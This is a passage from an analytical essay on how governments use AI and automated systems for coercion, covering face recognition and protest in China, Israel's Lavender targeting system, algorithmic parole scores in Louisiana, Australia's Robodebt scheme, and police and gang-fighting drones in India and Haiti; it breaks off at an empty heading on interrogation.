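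Several African governments have bought their systems from abroad, in some cases ready-made. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a Quartz article on Uganda, where the government used face recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down after anti-government protests. The government was also considering linking the system to the tax and immigration authorities, which would let it trace a protester's business as well as recognise his face. Bencherif's figure for African governments' spending on such technology doesn't show whether the technology has stopped anyone from protesting.

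### Whether face recognition reduces protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to measure this effect in China. They collected reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 and matched them by place and date with 28,023 contracts between face-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

Local governments buy face recognition in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an area the size of a large city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A simple comparison between places with more and less of the technology would therefore be misleading, because face recognition could appear to cause the protests that led officials to buy it.

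Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police chief controls. They had an algorithm choose from 18 measures, including rain, thunder and wind, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then asked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

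unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

Here "weather" means the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and all quantities are in standard deviations. The estimate of b is about 0.92, so with an average amount of police AI, an increase of one in "weather" goes with about 0.92 more unrest. The estimate of c is about −0.23, so with one standard deviation more AI, the same increase in "weather" goes with only about 0.69 more unrest, about a quarter less.

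High-resolution cameras alone made no detectable difference. But when police had bought more cameras and more AI, the effect of the weather fell by half according to the study's summary, or by a little over 60% when calculated from its coefficients. This makes sense if people are frightened of being recorded only when someone can identify them.

The standard error of the one-quarter estimate is about half the estimate's size, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The estimate becomes somewhat firmer when the model controls for local income, population and government revenue together.

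A more serious worry is that a police chief who buys face recognition may also do other things to prevent protest. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no significant effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how well run or modern a city is. The result barely changed when they accounted for police hiring, and neither past unrest nor local leaders' hopes of promotion explained it. But none of these checks would detect a chief who had also recruited more informers.

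The study also can't show how face recognition reduced unrest. Police may have arrested the organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they feared the police would identify them. Some may have moved their protests to a neighbouring prefecture, and the national total would then fall by less than the local figures suggest. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests and the rest were demands and threats, but the results were similar for each kind.

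Carrozza and colleagues' finding that recorded protests in China have kept rising doesn't contradict these results, because face recognition could weaken the response to a given provocation while the number of provocations grew. The results are good evidence that AI could help a government control protest. They are a poor guide to how much it helps now, because the unrest data end in 2020, two years before the White Paper protests and long before police could use today's language models.

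### Lavender

The Israeli army's Lavender system is the best-known case of a machine helping to choose people to kill. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the army had built the system to remove that bottleneck.

Abraham's account relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the Gaza war. The 20-second checks one of them described were mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong, and that it often attacked the men at home at night, with their families. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked when the men got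 home.

If the figures are right, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, at 20 seconds each, compared with more than 18 years at an hour each. An error rate of 10% would also put about 3,700 people on the list by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would miss nearly all of these errors if most were men mistaken for other men.

Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays interviews from the Guardian, reports that before the system was used, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off. One officer said that everyone there had lost people in Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. In this officer's account, the machine's lack of anger helped angry people to go on killing, whereas Arkin had hoped it would lead to more restraint.

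In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, say that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group or be close to one. Commanders can then set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target. A lower threshold would have produced a longer list, so 37,000 was not necessarily the system's estimate of how many militants there were.

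Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method that trains a model on confirmed examples of what it should find and a large number of unsorted cases. The confirmed examples would be known militants, and the unsorted cases would be everyone else in Gaza. Such a model is not given any confirmed civilians, so it may have trouble learning which habits militants share with their neighbours. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that could link people to armed groups because they shared a chat group or kept changing their phone or address. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it couldn't see exactly what data Lavender used. The war has forced most families to move, so changing phones and addresses is weak evidence that someone belongs to an armed group.

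The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. They told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people they could attack, and that they used no AI to identify militants or predict who was one. They also said that analysts had to check each target independently and that commanders weighed the expected harm to civilians before every strike.

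The army and the officers directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. Their accounts of human review conflict less, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Both could be true if analysts made the required check in 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such quick checks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army didn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that speed had mattered more than accuracy, but also that nobody could fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems.

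More officers have since described the system. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's term for expected civilian deaths. It draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (2026). UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel* reports that one of the soldiers says Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers and made mistakes. This needn't contradict the figure of 37,000 people, since a person can have more than one phone.

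The army called the testimony "completely false" (Jaffa, 2026, *Gaza documentary that received ‘longest ever Venice ovation’*). Raviv Drucker, an Israeli journalist, doubted that the filmmakers could have verified it, because some soldiers' stories had proved inaccurate when he tried to confirm them. Abraham answered that the filmmakers had verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they described, and that the Guardian's editors had seen the raw material (The Times of Israel, *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths*). Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, though some may be the same people and all are anonymous. Their testimony makes it more likely that officers relied heavily on Lavender, but it doesn't independently measure how often Lavender was wrong.

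Sania and colleagues say that the army has allegedly stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure, but that nobody has confirmed this. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armies in general are adopting AI faster than they can test it.

### Whether more targets led to more bombing

Besides Lavender, the army used other tools to produce targets, including the Gospel, which suggested buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that intelligence staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while in the fighting of May 2021 the machine produced 100 in one day. In the 35 days to 10 November 2023, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or nearly 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the whole 51-day war of 2014.

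Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the Israeli army could not have killed on this scale without AI. As evidence, he cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, in which the army's chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Within about a month, it had struck three times that number.

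But in the same account, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets", and told the air force to bring down buildings. An air force can do that without a list of names, as many did in the twentieth century. The army also gathered targets without AI, and the total of 15,000 isn't broken down by source. AI may have mattered less for making the bombing possible than for making it acceptable to the people carrying it out, as Ben Daniel also argues. Each strike had its own target, estimate of civilian deaths and approval, so an officer could regard it as a separate lawful decision, even if he would have refused an order to flatten a neighbourhood.

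The army automated part of its search for targets because the search was holding up the bombing. One officer told the Guardian that commanders kept shouting for more targets. The automation gave pilots and bomb crews more work.

### More suspects than officers

The same thing can happen to a police force. Suppose officers on patrol catch 100 people a week breaking a dress code, and each arrest takes two officers four hours. The arrests occupy 20 officers working 40-hour weeks. If cameras identify 10,000 offenders a week, arresting them all would occupy 2,000 officers. Even if the cameras replaced every patrol in the city, the police could have far more work than before.

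A government can avoid this by ignoring most of the alerts or by choosing a penalty that needs no arrest, and Iran has done both. Its cameras and registers made it easier to identify women who broke the hijab rules, and in 2024 it approved a law with tougher penalties and more surveillance. But the government halted the law after its Supreme National Security Council intervened, according to Gulf News' *Iran’s women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them*. Mahsa Amini's death in the custody of the morality police had set off a nationwide uprising in 2022, and the authorities seemed unwilling to risk another.

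By the summer of 2026 many Iranian women were going out with their hair uncovered. Arab News' *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) attributes the government's caution to war and economic pressure. Officials instead closed cafés that served unveiled women, including at least seven in Tehran on 19 July, according to Karimi and Lister in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*. Closing cafés took far fewer officers than arresting the customers, and put pressure on the owners to enforce the rule themselves.

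Kaviani, in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, reports that the hijab patrols had largely disappeared from the streets, though the law remained. Women were no longer obeying it, so cameras hadn't simply replaced the patrols. When the authorities later tried to tighten enforcement, they turned to people again. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* reports that they announced a "moral security" court in Tehran in August and that, according to the BBC's Persian service, the morality police had returned.

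China offers some evidence that surveillance can reduce the number of police a government needs. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. If face recognition deters people from protesting, or leads officers straight to the few who organise protests, the police have fewer crowds to control. But the departments reduced only their hiring and kept all the officers they already had.

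Surveillance therefore saves the most labour when a government is looking for a few people or when fear alone makes most people obey. In Iran fear was no longer enough, and in Gaza the army wanted to attack as many targets as it could find. In both places, better information gave the government more people to punish or kill. Unless it was willing to leave them alone, it needed more enforcers or a penalty that software could impose by itself.

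## Penalties decided by algorithm

Governments already use software to help decide fines, debts, prison sentences and release dates, but some leave officials much more discretion than others. A judge in Wisconsin can ignore a risk score, while a parole board in Louisiana cannot release most prisoners whose score is too high. For more than four years, an Australian program billed people for debts before any official had established that they owed anything.

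### Advice to a judge

The best-known ruling on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend.

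Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the formula because the company kept it secret, and that the score was based on how groups behave rather than on him. The court upheld his sentence, partly because the judge had given other reasons for it. Under the ruling, judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the report that contains it must warn them of the score's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

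It is hard to tell whether a judge has followed this rule. A judge who has seen the words "high risk" can justify a long sentence by the seriousness of the crime, and may sincerely believe that was the reason. But Kentucky judges drifted back to their old habits, which suggests that a score may have little lasting influence. Either way, a named judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the sentence.

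Some Chinese courts have software that helps judges decide the length of a sentence. Shanghai's 206 system, which dates from 2017, checks criminal files for missing evidence and can show a judge the sentences in similar cases. In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court barred AI from ever replacing judges in making rulings, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference and remain responsible for the result. In November 2024 the court released Faxin, a large language model for legal work.

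The 2022 opinion also encourages courts to use software that warns when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. This could help a defendant whose judge was unusually harsh. But a judge whose superiors see the warnings has a reason to stay close to the usual sentence, even in an unusual case. Advice can become hard to refuse even when no rule makes it binding, so a judge's freedom depends on who receives the warnings and how they respond.

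### Louisiana's binding score

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was due to go before Louisiana's parole board in September 2024. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges, had a clean disciplinary record, and had taken anger management classes and learned a trade. Two months before the hearing, prison officials told him he was no longer eligible. He told ProPublica and Verite News, which jointly investigated the scoring system behind the decision, that it was "like walking into a brick wall". The system, called TIGER, had rated him a moderate risk, and under a new law only prisoners rated low risk could ask the board for parole.

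TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a federal grant of $1.75 million to work out which prisoners most needed counselling, therapy or job training. A corrections official told the university that it also helped parole officers decide whom to spend time on and whom to "spot-check periodically". The parole board began to consider the scores in 2018 but could still free someone with a moderate score.

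*Senate Bill No. 5* by McMath, Seabaugh and colleagues (2024) took away that choice. A low-risk rating was already one of several conditions that let a prisoner win parole with two votes out of three instead of all three. The new law made the rating a condition of parole for nearly everyone and also required a unanimous vote. It doesn't name TIGER, but refers to any "validated risk assessment instrument" that the head of the corrections department has approved. The department can therefore change who gets a hearing by approving a different tool.

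The score is based mostly on the prisoner's past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and whether he has broken parole before. Nothing he does in prison to rehabilitate himself counts. Yet the same law requires him to complete an educational or job training course, any drug treatment he needs and, where the prison offers it, 100 hours of preparation for release. A prisoner can meet every condition within his control and still lose his parole hearing because the police first arrested him at 15.

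About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings when ProPublica investigated, though some would have been ineligible for parole anyway. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) describes a companion law that ended parole for nearly everyone whose offence was committed on or after 1 August 2024. The score therefore matters mainly to people who committed their crimes earlier, and their number will shrink. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole.

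Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the bill, argued that unrealistic applications were crowding out those of prisoners the board might safely release. But the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, and a moderate rating is weak evidence that an application is unrealistic. If 40 of every 100 people with a certain score would reoffend, the board can't tell from the score which 40, so barring everyone with that score also denies a hearing to the 60 who wouldn't. Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record when the board heard his case in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addictions, and the board voted unanimously to free him. Nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck.

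One man's success doesn't show that the board usually chose well. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that 22.2% of the people the board released returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. The board may have been good at picking safer prisoners, or supervision may have helped them after release. But a board that simply followed the scores might have done as well, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

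### How much of the fall in parole came from the score

In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and freed 858 people. In his first two years, it held 714 and freed 185. If it had kept approving 48% of applicants, those 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people. By this estimate, fewer hearings account for about three-quarters of the drop and a stricter board for the rest.

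TIGER caused only some of the fall in hearings. The law also requires three years without a serious disciplinary offence instead of one, and applied for only the last 17 months of the period. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that people convicted of violent crimes made up about 43% of prisoners in 2012 and more than 55% in 2025, which leaves fewer easy cases. TIGER's effect is clearer in the number of hearings cancelled because of the prisoner's score. The board cancelled at least 70 for this reason between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month, compared with the roughly 74 hearings a month it held before Landry.

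Prisoners who got a hearing could try to persuade the board, but its members became harsher too. Its approval rate fell to 26%, even though a growing share of the prisoners it saw had already passed the risk test. In August 2025 Ray Soileau, imprisoned for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him, asked for parole. His mother begged the board to free him, and the local assistant police chief supported him. Four members voted yes, but one voted no, which was enough to keep him in prison. He must wait five years to apply again.

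ProPublica also reports that the board did not have to apply the low-risk rule at hearings that released people for deportation. Many prisoners with high scores will still leave prison without parole, because state law shortens their sentences for good behaviour. The board has started to set supervision conditions for some of them. TIGER delays these prisoners' release, which postpones any risk they pose to the public by a few years.

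Several legal scholars think the bar may be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. As of late 2026, there was no sign of a lawsuit testing this argument against TIGER.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. The government had people's annual incomes from the tax office, but the law sets benefits fortnight by fortnight. The program therefore divided each person's income evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared this average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, it treated the difference as a sign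 of overpayment.

The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then stopped to study. Suppose a woman in the same position earned A$26,000 from July to December, then earned nothing from January to June while receiving a student benefit of A$450 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight.

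| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the program assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$450 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | Not claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$300 |

Over the 13 fortnights of study, the supposed overpayments add up to A$3,900. She reported her income truthfully and owes nothing.

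Such cases were normal. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the royal commission into the scheme, explains at Austaxpolicy that among people who had earnings while on benefits, under 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit earned a steady amount. Governments had spent decades encouraging people on benefits to take casual work, and the program then misread the irregular incomes that casual work produces.

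The government asked people to explain the discrepancy before it declared a debt. If they didn't provide enough information, it used the average. People therefore had to do the checking themselves, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) notes that many of them were in no position to challenge a government. An official could in principle correct a mistake, but only after the person accused had shown that there was one. For anyone who didn't reply or couldn't find the papers, the penalty was AI-decided, even though the program was simple.

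Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

Human checks would have cost far less than the scandal did. If an official had spent a full working day on each of the 433,000 cases, the scheme would have needed about 450 officials for as long as it ran. At A$100,000 a year each, they would have cost roughly A$200 million. The two class action settlements come to about A$660 million, including legal and administrative costs, on top of refunds of what the government had taken. AAP puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure roughly equals the settlements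 plus all the withdrawn debts, many of which nobody had paid. Proper checks would also have shown that many of the debts did not exist, which may be why the government, which was counting on the money, did not hurry to introduce such checks.

Undoing the penalties has taken much longer than imposing them. The government promised refunds and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS says about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to those who asked for an individual assessment will start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

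The courts' view of who was to blame also changed. In 2021 the Federal Court found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and in its summary it repeated the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Five years later the settlement covered a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knowingly or recklessly abuse their powers. Beach wrote that the scheme's authors had acted "in contumelious disregard of individual rights". The people responsible could still be identified despite the automation, but it took a royal commission to do it.

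### Fines and the force behind them

Speed cameras show when an automatic penalty can work fairly well. A camera measures a car's speed and photographs its number plate, and the registered owner gets a fine. In many places someone checks the photograph first, but nobody needs to judge the driver's character or what he deserves, because lawmakers have defined the offence as exceeding a set speed. They have often made the owner liable as well, so the police don't have to prove who was driving. The designers of Robodebt treated benefit claims as equally simple, even though their records didn't contain the number they needed.

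Record-based penalties such as fines are easy to automate because the state needs only a name and the power to change a record. Each additional fine costs almost nothing to issue, and the person fined has to make the effort to object. If half of those wrongly fined decide an appeal isn't worth the trouble, the government will see only half of its mistakes.

A government can also collect the money without force if it has access to it. Australia deducted Robodebts from later benefits, took tax refunds and recovered money from bank accounts. People on benefits were especially easy to penalise because the government paid part of their income. A ruler could use the same power to stop critics' pensions, without needing police officers who were willing to hurt anyone.

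Someone who works for cash and has no bank account is harder to penalise through records. Courts in England can send bailiffs to take a debtor's goods, and can jail a person who wilfully refuses to pay a fine. American courts may also jail people for not paying, but in *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983) the US Supreme Court held that a judge must first ask whether they could have paid. A government can cancel a driving licence automatically, but if the person keeps driving, an officer has to stop the car. Governments therefore need to send bailiffs or police less often when they can reach more of people's income and property through records.

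### Death sentences

No court is publicly known to have let an AI system choose a death sentence, but a judge could have followed a chatbot's suggestion without leaving a trace. China is thought to execute more people than any other country. Its Supreme People's Court must approve every death sentence that is to be carried out immediately, and the court's own opinion forbids AI from replacing the judges who do so.

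A risk score could influence a death sentence even if jurors still made the decision. In Texas, jurors in a capital case must decide whether the defendant would probably commit further violent crimes and remain a threat to society. He can't be sentenced to death unless they agree unanimously that he would. Programs such as COMPAS are designed to estimate the risk of future crimes, so a prosecutor could present a score as evidence on that question. Jurors might find it hard to set aside a number that seemed to be the answer to the judge's question.

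### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It still allows AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A European version of TIGER would be a borderline case, because it uses convictions, which are objective facts, but combines them with a person's work history to predict future crimes.

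The Act allows AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, but classes it as high-risk, along with many of the tools police use to assess the risk of reoffending. The makers and users of these systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

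The Act would probably not cover Robodebt, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Older European data protection rules, which have applied since 2018, do cover simple programs. They generally forbid decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, such as the chance to have a human intervene. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning would make it difficult to call TIGER mere advice, since the parole board must follow it.

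Robodebt was illegal under existing Australian law, without any law about AI, because income averaging alone had never been a lawful basis for claiming a debt. A tribunal rejected the method in many individual cases, and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. But the government kept the program running until Amato's case and a class action forced it to defend the method in the Federal Court.

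## Arrest, crowd control, prisons and interrogation

Software that imposes a fine can't arrest someone who refuses to pay it. Police forces have used machines for some physical work that can be done from a distance, including dropping tear gas and killing people. Humans still do nearly all the work that requires physically holding someone.

### Tear gas in Chandigarh

On 15 August 2026, India's Independence Day, the protest group Qaumi Insaaf Morcha tried to march into the northern city of Chandigarh to reach the governor's residence. Its earlier protests there had mostly ended in violence, and police blocked the road with three layers of barricades. Some protesters pulled the barricades away with tractors, and a few arrived with swords. The police then dropped tear gas from a drone, according to the Hindustan Times. An operator flew it from a safe position overlooking the crowd. Police used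 a second drone to watch the protest and a third to talk to the protesters.

Police used 100 tear gas shells that day and threw most of them by hand. Pushpendra Kumar, the city's inspector general of police, said that a drone could place the gas more accurately and that its operator could turn it back if the gas might harm civilians. The drone also kept officers away from the crowd, whose stones injured at least eight officers, and spared them from throwing gas into the wind.

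With more drones, police could have dropped all 100 shells from the air, so the number thrown by hand is a poor guide to what they could automate. The officers at the barricades would be harder to replace, because tear gas makes people leave a street, but somebody has to stop them from coming back, put the barricades up again and disarm the men with swords.

Kumar said police would use the drone only in exceptional cases where officers risked injury. That condition rules out little, because officers risk injury at almost any violent protest. Chandigarh's police copied the idea from the neighbouring state of Haryana, which had used such drones on protesting farmers in 2024. An operator far from the crowd might be more restrained, as Arkin hoped robots would be. But the Policing Project, an American research centre, worries that the operator might be readier to use force against people who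 look like figures on a screen.

### Killing from a distance in Dallas and Haiti

Dallas police became the first police force to kill a suspect with a robot when they killed Micah Johnson in 2016, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022). Officers set off the robot's bomb themselves, and a grand jury later declined to charge them. When San Francisco was debating whether its police could do the same, the ACLU of San Diego still called it the only such killing in the country.

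Killing by remote-controlled drone has become routine in Haiti. Criminal gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and in March 2025 a government unit called the Task Force began to attack them with small explosive drones. The unit consists of police officers, soldiers and foreign contractors, according to the UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026). Nearly 200 contractors work for Vectus Global, a company run by the former American commando Erik Prince, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The pilot watches the drone's video feed through a headset until the drone explodes.

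Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) reports that drones killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. At least 43 adults and 17 children among them, about 5% of the dead, reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. The true share could be higher, since victims can easily be labelled gang members when nobody investigates their deaths.

Il Post calculates that each drone killed about eight people on average, whereas a drone in Ukraine usually kills one, and points out that Haiti's neighbourhoods are crowded. The calculation assumes that each operation used one drone, but *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) reports more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026. Many operations therefore probably used several drones, each killing fewer people.

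In Haiti's drone strikes, a person controls both the drone's flight and its weapon, according to Human Rights Watch. The government has not made the chain of command public, so it is much less clear who chooses the targets. The UN human rights office says that some or even most of the strikes could be targeted killings of people the attackers had identified in advance. UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach* says Haiti's judicial authorities do not appear to have investigated whether the strikes were legal.

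Human control did not prevent one of the worst attacks. On 20 September 2025, a gang leader in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood was about to hand out presents to children for his birthday when a drone exploded nearby. It killed nine children aged 3 to 12 and an adult who did not belong to a gang. Without an investigation, the public can't know whether the pilot failed to see the children or saw them and attacked anyway.

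Drones killed or injured fewer people outside the gangs later in 2026. The first-quarter total was 69, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a statement from the UN's office in the country. ABC Color's *Más de 1.400 personas fueron asesinadas en Haití entre abril y junio* (2026) reports nine for the second quarter. For the third, Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports at least four dead and ten injured, apparently on the same basis. Justin Gorkowski, an American colonel who helps oversee a UN-backed force in Haiti, told Congress in July that the strikes were becoming more "discriminant". The figures fit his claim, but fewer strikes would also lower them, and Il Post says the campaign has slowed recently because gangs left some of the central neighbourhoods.

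The drones have made gang leaders more cautious, and Prince says that quicker air support has ended the weekly ambushes of police trucks. But the UN panel found in March 2026 that the security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory. Global Issues reports that gang members they had driven out of two neighbourhoods earlier in the year gradually came back. A clergyman told Il Post that drones had helped the police capture an important mountain checkpoint, but that soldiers and police were too few to stay in the neighbourhoods they had recently taken. This strongly supports the view that machines can't subdue a population alone.

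The campaign also offers some support for Roff's fear that rulers will need fewer enforcers. A small unit with fewer than 200 foreigners could kill more than a thousand people, so Haiti's government did not have to persuade thousands of soldiers to fire on their own neighbourhoods. The foreigners can refuse orders, but they don't belong to the society they are attacking, and Davidson thinks belonging to it is a large part of what restrains soldiers. Replacing the pilots with AI would save little in wages because there are so few. AI pilots would matter more to a government that wanted to attack thousands of people at once.

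### Holding someone without killing him

An officer making an arrest has to keep control of the suspect after grabbing him, whereas a gunman's task ends when the bullet hits. The officer must use enough force to prevent escape without killing the suspect, and the right amount keeps changing. A grip that barely holds a strong young man could break an old woman's wrist. People who can't breathe may thrash as if resisting, so a robot that pressed harder whenever someone struggled could suffocate them, a mistake human officers sometimes make too.

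Even a very low rate of fatal mistakes would be hard to accept. Suppose a country's police make a million arrests a year using robots that kill one in every 10,000 people they restrain. The robots would kill 100 people a year, including some arrested for minor offences such as shoplifting. Explosive drones don't have to meet this standard because their operators intend to kill.

Searching a suspect is also difficult. An officer has to feel through several layers of clothing for a knife, avoid touching a needle, and tell a phone from a small pistol while the suspect twists around. Relatives may be pulling at the officer's sleeve. Someone then has to get the suspect downstairs and into a car, and notice if he falls ill on the way.

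Police mostly use robots for work other than arresting people. American police use them as first responders, to help in pursuits and on patrol, according to the Policing Project's *Police Robots*. The robots vary in how much they can do without a person, as *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) notes, but if one is sent to look for a gunman, officers still have to arrest him. In 2024 police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou tested a spherical patrol robot that, according to its maker, can fire a net. Someone would still have to untangle the person it caught, search him and take him away.

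In June 2026, readers of Schneier's *Robot Police Officers* (2026) discussed a drone that had taken a knife from a suspect. Several pointed out that he hadn't moved or tried to hold on to the knife, and one asked whether he was already dead. Removing the knife may well have protected the officers, but we can learn little from it about how a machine would handle a suspect who fought back.

A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in July 2026 would ban using robots to physically restrain people but would let police use robots in some circumstances, such as emergencies with an imminent threat, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*.

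A government that doesn't care whether suspects survive can kill them and avoid the difficulty of automating arrest. It may then kill people it would once have arrested, because its machines are better at killing than at arresting. But a dead suspect can't name his accomplices or stand trial, so even a brutal government will want some suspects alive. It can also make people report to a police station by freezing their bank accounts until they do. Officers would then have to arrest only the people who stayed away.

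### Prisons

Robots should find it easier to work in a prison than on a street, because the government designs the building and knows who is in it. In 2012 South Korea tested robot guards at a prison in Pohang. They were meant to patrol the corridors, watch for signs of violence or suicide and let staff talk to prisoners remotely, but not to restrain anyone. Hong Kong's prison service said in 2019 that it was testing cameras that detect fights and a robotic arm that searches prisoners' faeces for drugs. As of late 2026, no prison is publicly known to use robots to restrain prisoners.

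Prisons have a strong financial reason to automate the job of watching prisoners. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four officers working 40 hours each. But a prison also pays guards to be nearby in an emergency. Suppose a prison has ten cell blocks with one officer in each at night, and it replaces all ten officers with cameras. It would still need people to break up a fight or stop a prisoner from hanging himself. A shared team of five would halve the night staff, but it could handle only one serious emergency at a time and might have to come from the far end of the prison.

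Guards also depend on prisoners' cooperation. The sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey for *The Society of Captives* (1958) and found that guards could not run it by force alone. They overlooked minor offences, and in return the prisoners mostly did their work and stayed quiet. A machine that reported every offence would break this bargain. The prison could program it to overlook some, but prisoners would have years to learn which ones, and which areas the cameras didn't cover.

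### Interrogation

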